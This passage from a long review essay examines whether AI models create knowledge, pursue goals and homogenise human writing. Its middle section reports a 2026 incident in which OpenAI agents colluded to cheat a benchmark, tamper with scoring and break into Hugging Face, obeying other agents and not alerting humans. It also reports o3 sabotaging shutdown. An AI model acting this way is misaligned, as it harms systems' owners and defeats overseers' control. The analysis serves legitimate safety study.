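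Farrell and colleagues' milder view, that models might reveal patterns in human knowledge and so guide human explorers, fits Turturean's run better. The copies connected results from several parts of mathematics. But they also did the exploring, so the view understates what happened.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof fits the source claim better than the novelty claim. The conjecture, the definitions and most of the tools came from people, and the system began by looking for human ideas. Someone who thinks of the models as an extremely good library would expect this reliance on people, but not the new theorem it led to.

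### What automatic checking explains

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check both the answers that a model practises on and its finished proofs. A computer can't check a theory of inflation or a diagnosis in the same way, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how well models can do such work.

This is a good objection, but it considerably revises the novelty claim, from the view that models do not create knowledge to the view that they create it where checking is easy. The revised claim could turn out to be true of many fields or only a few.

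A checker also does less than the objection suggests. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't pick which statements are worth trying to prove. Turturean's timeline gives some idea of how the system chose them. The first main result it proposed was the inequality that counts both costs, but this was not among the first it proved. The second, a method for passing from yes-or-no functions to polynomials in general, was the sixth it proved. The system evidently committed to ideas well before it could justify them, as a mathematician does. However, the timeline covers only ideas that ended up in the paper, so it doesn't show how many bad ones the system tried.

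Not every result had a Lean certificate. According to *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI warned that some of its October results without one could have issues. Mathematicians have to check proofs without a certificate by reading them, which is slow. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet.

### Whether the model or the system made the discovery

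Another reply is that the discoverer is a system made up of a language model, a search procedure, a checker and some people, rather than the model alone. Marcus uses a version of this argument to credit the progress to hybrid systems. Turturean's harness coordinated many copies of the model, and he selected the problem and told them when to push further. Aaronson says he does not know how much the harness contributed compared with the model.

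Other results needed much simpler software. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which holds that in any network that stays in one piece when any single link is removed, a collection of loops can cover every link exactly twice. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that all it took was telling the model not to give up. The mathematician Noga Alon was surprised that the proof was so short.

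Systems from more than one company have this ability. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic counterpart to the question of whether P equals NP, and a proof that they differ means, roughly, that certain formulas have no short method of calculation. The two proofs gave different lower limits on the size of the calculation, so one was not simply a copy of the other.

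Even where the whole system deserves the credit, that does not support the novelty claim. Gopnik told Cowen that science also depends on institutions, and that a community can reach the right answer when some people trust established theories and others follow new evidence. Nobody concludes from this that scientists only imitate. If a system consisting mostly of copies of a language model proves an important theorem, such systems can create knowledge, whichever part receives the credit.

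### Experiments in the laboratory

Gopnik's best remaining reply is that mathematics does not require contact with the physical world. In her theory, innovation comes from testing beliefs against a changing environment. She told Cowen that two-year-olds do this and that language models do it badly, and she pointed to the large gap between language models and robots.

Taken as a definition, this awkwardly implies that a human mathematician who proves a theorem at a desk is not innovating either. Bad ideas can also be exposed within mathematics, since a single counterexample refutes a conjecture, as Lovett and Zhang's inequality shows. But a mathematician can usually look for a counterexample by thinking or computing, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow and may get a misleading answer from a contaminated sample. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis therefore might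 not be able to run a good experiment. In the blicket studies, models did choose informative tests, but in small simulated problems with known answers.

Cowen had some basis for saying that models already designed experiments in biology. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, described Robin, a system of AI agents that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells in the retina to clear away debris and suggested drugs to try. People carried out the tests, and Robin analysed the data and identified ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. It then proposed an experiment to find out how the drug worked. The results pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.

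That second experiment is close to what Gopnik asked for. She told Cowen that when scientists and children see something surprising, they intervene to explain or reproduce it, and that this drives them to change their theories. Robin's experiment had the same purpose and produced a lead that the researchers working with it did not have. But the finding was modest, came from cells in a dish, and is far from showing that the drug helps patients.

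In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds, the cost of producing the protein was about 40% below the previous best.

The model could not have found the new recipe in text, because nobody knew how well those mixtures would work until the robots tried them, so it is hard to call this imitation. But a better recipe does not necessarily explain anything, and Gopnik's inverse problem is about working out what causes what. The experiment also resembled mathematics more than most laboratory work does, because it had a single number to improve. A harder test would be an experiment whose result contradicts the model's own hypothesis.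 The model would then have to find a cause that nobody had suspected and design the next experiment to confirm it.

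## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the claim that models have no goals

People chose the aims of the laboratory experiments that Robin and GPT-5 designed. In July 2026, however, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents ran experiments that nobody had asked for, to find out how an automatic scorer would judge their work. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about the scoring. The incident is the most serious test so far of the agency claim, that models have no goals of their own.

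### What the agents were after

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, the agent is told to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed no other approach. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

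The agents were supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that the others also used. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

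*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the three investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat that let them work out the flag for any task. But agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also read a record of each run to check how the agent got its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have stopped on the first night and passed by submitting the flags. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that nothing the agents did after finding this method improved their scores.

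Over the next few days, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer they expected. They tried to swap the target program for an easier one, alter the records of their own runs and tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR had other AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and most of those 100 had several reasons for joining.

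| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or earlier records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls "a primary driver" of the incident. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test by cheating.

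These motives are the least certain part of METR's findings. METR spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and there was no time to check the classifications in detail. The counts of agents and messages are much more certain, because METR could trace messages back to the runs that produced them.

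### Rules, orders and sacrifices

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, along with the facts that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. A few declined to take part, but of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. No agent alerted a human, and METR's search found at most six that considered it.

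Agents often gave one another's orders more weight than their original instructions. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. Agents could also restrain one another. One asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent, which had found the credentials that made the attack possible, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first dropped the idea.

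Some agents risked their own success to help others. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch its own work being scored. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the others on what the scorer did. The program could not help the agent that left it, whose run would be over, but it could ruin that agent's result. Several agents tried it anyway. The agent that proposed the idea deleted its own program minutes before submitting, after estimating that the program had less than a 5% chance of being useful and more than a 10% chance of spoiling the agent's result.

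### A goal, a role or a reward

There are at least three ways to explain this behaviour, and they lead to different expectations. The agents may have pursued a goal. They may have continued text in which characters pursue a goal, as an actor speaks a part. Or the goal may have been in the reward OpenAI used in training and in the software that kept the agents running.

| Reading | Persistence | Obstacles | Changed instructions |
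|---|---|---|---|
| The agents pursued a goal | They continue until they reach it or learn that they already have | They look for another route to the same end | They follow orders that help and get around orders that do not |
| They continued a story about a goal | They continue while the text still fits the character | They do what such a character would do next | A new scene brings out a different character |
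| The goal belonged to the reward and the software | They continue while the software runs, if training rewarded not giving up | They use the kinds of trick that training rewarded | Words matter less than changes to the tasks, tools or training |

The best evidence that the agents had a goal is their mistake about the scorer. If their actual scores had controlled what they did, they would have submitted their flags on the first night. Any explanation of why they kept working for days has to mention a check that existed only in what they had read and inferred. People explain each other's behaviour the same way when they say a burglar drilled into an empty safe because he believed it held money.

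The agents also changed their conclusions as evidence came in. When the virtual computers they ran on began to reset unexpectedly, some agents blamed memory errors. Others then reported resets without any shortage of memory, and that explanation lost support. Some agents later made overconfident predictions about the resets, which others quickly showed were wrong.

It is harder to say which goal the agents had. Each began with its own task, but some stopped reasoning about what would help with that task and worked on whatever might help the group. An agent that ruins its own result to inform the others is not pursuing the goal OpenAI gave it. Perhaps these agents acquired a new goal, as recruits do when they join an army. But if an agent's goal can change within hours of reading a message board, knowing its current goal doesn't help much in predicting what it will do a week later.

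### Role-play "all the way down"

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known version of the second reading. A chatbot conversation usually begins with text, hidden from the user, that introduces a character such as a helpful assistant. The model then continues the conversation as that character probably would. Stories about AI systems that attack people to protect themselves are common in the training text, so a suitable prompt can lead the model to play that character too.

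Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model that agrees to do the same doesn't choose an object, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. They argue that the model likewise never settles on one character, but maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

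This explains some of the incident's strangest features. An agent could take a single word from a stranger as permission because, in a story about a team of hackers, someone says "go" and the team moves. The agents' talk of a "collective" and of sacrifice also sounds like fiction. A new agent would naturally join the attack if all the text in front of it described agents attacking.

The account fits the agents of 2026 less well in other respects. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had used a great deal of it on the internal model. They also mention in a footnote that a model playing twenty questions could easily avoid the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue. The agents in July had something like this, since they wrote out their reasoning and left notes. The agent that started the message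 board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. If the software had regenerated one of the new agent's replies, the project would probably have continued, because the aim was already in the notes.

Shanahan and colleagues anticipated the difficulty when they wrote that once a system's role-play can affect the world, for example by sending email, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look "a little moot". They still denied that the underlying model has any goals. Their account therefore separates the model from the characters it produces, and it was the characters, given real tools, that attacked Hugging Face.

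### What training and software explain

OpenAI's explanation is closest to the third reading. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also became more common. OpenAI believes it began as a side effect of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

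The tasks also contributed. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to do a very large amount of reasoning did most of the damage. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal prompt and software.

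A drop that large is strong evidence against a fixed goal that the model has in every situation, but it is less reassuring about safety. As a rough illustration, a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds.

The third reading explains well where the behaviour came from, but it does not exclude the first. The reward had its effect before July, so whatever guided the agents that month was something training had left in the model. In the same way, an animal's hunger is its own, even though hunger evolved because animals that ate survived.

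Researchers could better separate these readings by truthfully telling half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents with the goal of passing would then submit their flags and stop. If training had instead given the agents a habit of tampering, many would continue anyway. If they were playing a role, their response would depend on how much the situation still resembled a heist. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports such a test.

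### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would probably have doubted that a system's real goals are a further fact behind all this. He argued that people can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them, which he called the intentional stance. In his view, if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He accepted that even a thermostat qualifies in a minimal way, which Shalizi denies. The stance worked fairly well in July. Someone who assumed that the agents wanted to pass ExploitGym would have expected them to lose interest in any part of Hugging Face that had nothing to do with scoring. The main coordinator of the cheating research did seem to lose interest once its helpers found no connection,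 although METR notes that it may just have reached the end of its run. But the stance would not have predicted the hundredfold drop. Knowing how OpenAI designed the prompt and the software is more useful for predicting that.

### What it matters to Hugging Face

The damage was much the same under either reading. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company revoked and replaced credentials, strengthened the controls on its systems, hired forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It would have had to do all this whether the intruder was an agent with a goal, a convincing imitation of one, or a group of criminals. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar point from the defenders' side, arguing that what was new was the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model".

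Which reading is right matters more for predicting whether it will happen again. If the agents were playing a part, a different prompt may be enough to prevent a repeat. If they acted from a habit learned in training, it will probably return in other settings until developers train it away. If a model has a goal that it keeps across settings, it may behave well under the normal prompt and badly when an opportunity arises. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to examine what "motives" lay behind such behaviour and how training produced them. By then, METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

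### Experiments on goals in 2025

In a controlled study in 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether language models use all of their ability when given a goal. They measured how well each model did the parts of a task, such as estimating the height of a block or planning a tower, and calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used its full ability. Most models did worse than that, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The models therefore seemed less than fully committed to the goals people gave them.

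The same year, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested how long models keep a goal. They gave AI agents an objective in a simulated stock market, then pressured them to pursue a different one. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its objective almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. But all the models drifted somewhat, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the preceding text. The long persistence supports the first reading of the July incident, while the repetition fits the second.

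Shutdown experiments are just as ambiguous. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the sabotage disappeared. In that test, the model had apparently been pursuing a goal that came from the user, which was to finish an assignment under conflicting instructions.

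### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal at all. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

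Suppose three AI assistants each have to order 100 chairs for a conference, and a researcher runs each of them four times.

| Assistant | Chairs ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 100, 120, 100, 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

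Assistants A and B are equally inaccurate, but A behaves as if it had been told to order 110 chairs, while B is only erratic. C has both problems.

Hägele and colleagues measured this for Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the share was also larger in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones. For larger Qwen3 models, this share was smaller on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

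Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 90 to 5 and variance from 10 to 5, the total error drops from 100 to 10, but incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. Something similar happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster. They learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. That resembles an agent with the right goal and poor control rather than a system with no goal.

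Low incoherence does not prove that a system has a goal either. For programming tasks, the study recorded which tests a model's code passed. If a task is impossible and the code fails every test in every run, the variance is zero and the model counts as perfectly coherent, even if it tried a different approach each time.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But in their tasks the training objective matched what people wanted, and they worry that bias would come to dominate when the two don't match. OpenAI's training had reinforced cheating, so the July 2026 break-in is the kind of case they were worried about.

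The study examined models one at a time, so it could not measure the effects of agents working together, as they did in the incident. Averaging the answers of several runs reduces variance, but Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for irreversible actions. The message board gave the agents another way to correct errors. They repeated one another's experiments, warned one another about methods that had crashed a run, and took over work when an agent's run ended. They also overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause, but a project could still continue after many of its agents had failed. A group of erratic agents may therefore be more persistent than any of its members.

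### Whether a system with goals has to be an optimiser

Farrell and Shalizi rely on Hägele and colleagues in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", although an optimiser adjusts their parameters during training, and that models increasingly become "hot messes" the longer they reason. They use this to argue against replacing government officials with AI, and it is sensible as a warning about that idea.

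This finding does not show that the models have no goals. Herbert Simon, whose work Farrell and Shalizi build on, argued that people do not optimise either, but "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. A person who takes the first decent flat she sees still had the goal of finding somewhere to live. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent, so if incoherence ruled out having goals, it would rule them out for some of the most intelligent people.

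Hägele and colleagues make a narrower claim than Farrell and Shalizi. They say that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers. How far that training has succeeded is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

### What is left of the agency claim

Shanahan and colleagues say that a bare language model, trained only to continue text, has no goals of its own. That claim is still reasonable after the July incident, because every agent involved ran on a model with further training and in software that gave it tools.

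It is no longer reasonable to deny that AI agents pursue outcomes nobody asked for. The agents in July kept trying to get past the scorer as one method after another failed, and they used means that their instructions ruled out. Calling this role-play gives no reason to expect different behavior from them. Their goal was most useful for predicting what they did once they were on the message board. Whether an agent would get that far depended more on its prompt, its budget and whether its task was possible than on its goal.

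A more careful claim is that models have no lasting goals that they bring to every situation. This fits most of the evidence, including the hundredfold drop and the shutdown experiments. But similar incidents at several companies suggest that some models have a lasting tendency to cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. Such a tendency may not count as a goal, but people who run computer systems have to plan for it in much the same way.

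Gopnik's own test, whether a system explores the world by itself and revises its ideas, is harder to pass. The agents did some of this when they investigated the scorer and the resets, although people had set the original task and the agents' world consisted of computers. The clearest remaining difference from a child is that what they learned stayed on the message board rather than in the model when their runs ended. The board became a cultural technology that the agents had made for themselves. METR found that a later group of agents discovered what the first group had left there and adopted a method of signing messages that the first group had worked out.

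## Whether language models make writing and thought more alike

The agents on OpenAI's message board picked up working habits from one another within days. More than a billion people now use language models and may also be picking up habits from them. Farrell and colleagues suggested in the *Science* article that the models might make culture more uniform. This suggestion is a useful test of the cultural technology framing because it concerns the models' effect on people, and whether it is true does not depend on how capable the models become.

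### Why training could make writing more uniform

Like other statistical models, a language model tends to do best on common cases and worst on rare ones. It has learned from many best-man speeches, but perhaps from no speeches for a lighthouse keeper's retirement. If millions of people accept its suggestions, their writing should become more like what was already common. Farrell and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Max Weber's fear that markets and bureaucracies would make life deadeningly uniform.

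A model that matched human text perfectly would also match its variety, so the argument needs a reason why models would lose some of that variety. Training on human ratings can provide one. Suppose people open application letters in four ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Two letters picked at random will open the same way 30% of the time. If raters reward only the most common opening, tilting the model towards that reward (with r = 1 and β = 1) raises that opening's share to 64%, and two letters will open the same way 46% of the time.

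*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that language models make writing and thought more alike both because they are trained to predict text and because they are tuned on human ratings. An early experiment by Padmakumar and He, described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), points mainly to the ratings. They compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a base model, and with a model tuned on human feedback. Only the tuned model made the essays significantly more alike.

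Farrell and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that people could use models to draw out the variety of perspectives in the training text. For example, models that encode different perspectives might debate one another and produce hybrids. The article allows for both outcomes, so neither could refute it, but the evidence can show what happens in ordinary use and whether deliberate design changes it.

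### Measuring how alike two texts are

Many of these studies use cosine similarity. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For two lists A and B,

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

where A · B is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the lists as arrows in space.

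Suppose the lists had only two numbers, one for how much a story is about the sea and one for how much it is about family. Anna's story scores (5, 0) and Ben's scores (3, 4). A · B is 15 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 15/25 = 0.60. Then a chatbot suggests that they both write about a daughter who inherits a fishing boat. Anna's new story scores (4, 3) and Ben's still scores (3, 4), so the similarity rises to 24/25 = 0.96. Anna's new story may well be better than her old one, but she can't tell that it is more like Ben's unless she reads his.

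The scores depend on the embedding model and the task, so a 0.4 in one study cannot be compared with a 0.4 in another. They also mix what a text is about with how its author worded it.

### Individual gains and collective losses

In the best-known experiment, Doshi and Hauser offered some of 293 writers story ideas from a language model (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024). Readers preferred the stories written with this help, and the less creative writers gained most. Lee reports in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (2026) that novelty ratings rose by 8.1% for the writers who could get up to five ideas. Their stories also became more similar to one another, by 8.9% of the range of similarity found among unaided writers' stories.

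de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of this kind. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a piece of work made with AI would then resemble its group more closely than one made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. An earlier review by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger loss of diversity, about 0.86 standard deviations, alongside a gain of about 0.27 in creative performance. The size probably depends on the task. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such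 as improving public transport.

Whether writing becomes more alike also depends on what people ask the model to do. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native speakers of English write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from a model, and some thought of their own metaphor and had the model help explain it. The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the centre of its group.

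| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI refines the writer's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Dong and Yakura found that people's metaphors became more alike when a language model supplied ideas, but that having the model refine people's own metaphors made no significant difference. When they measured each metaphor together with its explanation, however, the refined texts had also become more alike. Refinement had left people's ideas varied but made their style more similar.

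Independent raters gave higher scores to metaphors written with the model's ideas. Each writer therefore has a good reason to accept the model's suggestions, even though the group's metaphors become less varied.

### Essays that move in the same direction

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Heavy users, who had the model write much of their essay, took neither side 68.9% more often than people without a model. They also found their essays less creative and less like their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Light users' essays were about as varied as those written without a model.

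The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, and people with no firm opinion about money may be more likely both to rely on it and to write a neutral essay. A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had been small and gone in many directions. The models made larger changes in much the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. Where one student had written that America was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars, Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently.

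These results support the prediction but not the whole explanation for it. The essays moved to an area with no human essays, at least on the researchers' two-dimensional map, whereas a pull towards the human average should have moved them towards the middle of the human ones. Similarly, the word "delve" was almost absent from scientific papers before 2023, so its spread cannot be due to the models favouring what scientists already wrote. Later stages of training seem to give the models tendencies of their own, which then spread.

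Another experiment fits the original explanation better. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, describes a study in which Indians and Americans wrote with AI autocompletion. The writing within each group became more alike, and the Indians' phrasing became more American. The suggestions also reduced Indian traditions such as Diwali to generic descriptions.

### What remains after people stop

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days. At the start, the average similarity of answers was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other group. A month after the experiment, when everyone worked alone, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other. The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity had mostly disappeared by then, so the increased similarity seems to have lasted longer than the creative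 benefit. The study was small, and its last test was a single task about uses for a sponge. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect persists, but from few studies.

Changes of opinion can last for weeks too. In one experiment that 刘 describes, researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or oppose social media. Its suggestions affected what people wrote, and their views still differed in a survey several weeks later. This is evidence that models can persuade people, but persuasion makes a population more uniform only if most people use models that lean the same way.

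### Published writing and scientific papers

Outside the laboratory, the clearest change is in style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined more than 880,000 texts. When models polished or rewrote texts, the main content survived, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, or about 11% to 29% in standard deviation. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, in sources that included Reddit stories, news and academic papers.

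The evidence on scientific topics is weaker. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 when they share none. This distance stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been falling since long before ChatGPT. In biomedicine it fell faster after 2022, but most of that decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and each author's contribution.

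This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the range of topics. But a smaller change could go undetected, because two random papers have so little in common that the average distance is always close to 1. *More of the same?* (2026) looked for similar passages instead and found them in a growing share of papers. The share was already rising before language models, but it rose most as scientists adopted them.

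*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by James Evans, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, reports the conflict between individual and group on a larger scale. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. This pattern matches the prediction, but the cause is different. Most of this AI was older machine learning rather than chatbots, and Hao and colleagues think it drew researchers to subjects with plenty of data.

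Other studies find that AI broadens research. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more novel combinations of ideas. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that scientists whose papers show more signs of AI writing explore more fields, although they already explored more before chatbots. These findings are compatible with a collective narrowing, because scientists can each broaden their work and still become more alike if they all expand into the same areas.

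AI may make style more uniform in some settings and ideas more uniform in others. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code entered in programming contests on the website Kaggle became more alike in its literal wording, but the contestants' approaches did not. For example, contestants increasingly used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams, as the starting number for random choices. After ChatGPT appeared, the vocabulary of college admissions essays became more varied while their themes became more alike, according to research by Moon and colleagues cited in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025). One possible reason for the difference is that a contest score rewards an unusual approach that works, whereas an applicant gets no such feedback on an unusual theme.

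### Designing for variety

*Diverse AI Personas* also tests the more hopeful possibility in the *Science* article. It repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story ideas from a model playing ten different characters. The stories were about as varied as the ones people wrote on their own. 刘 describes a training method called DARLING that rewards answers for being different from one another as well as good. If ratings cause much of the uniformity, changing what developers reward is a sensible remedy.

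However, models playing different characters are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of their human writers and had them produce metaphors. The best model reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI. Making the output more random increased diversity until the text began to break down. In the one setting that went much further, about one word in seven was gibberish.

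Using models from several companies may also add less variety than it once did. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over that period. On a broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The larger drop may partly reflect the length of the answers, because Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses at once, and long lists tend to look alike. They have not yet tested for this.

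### Chains of copying

Researchers in cultural evolution study how ideas change as they spread by using transmission chains, in which one person retells a story, the next retells that version, and so on. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield tried this with ChatGPT in 2023 and found that it tended to preserve the same kinds of material that people do, such as threats, bad news and details that fit gender stereotypes. Jérémy Perez and colleagues later found that texts drifted more strongly towards particular forms when the instructions to the models were open-ended. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a chain that alternated between generating a picture and describing it. It ended in bland stock images, even though the systems were not trained further.

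Human chains also drift towards favourite forms, but a few similar models now take part in many chains at once, which may be new. People can also react in ways that a closed chain of models cannot. According to 刘, Acerbi told *Nature* that new small cultures keep appearing even as some larger measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, decline. Some writers now avoid words that sound like AI, and Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve" became much less common in 2025, which they attribute to newer models as well as public awareness.

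### Print and search

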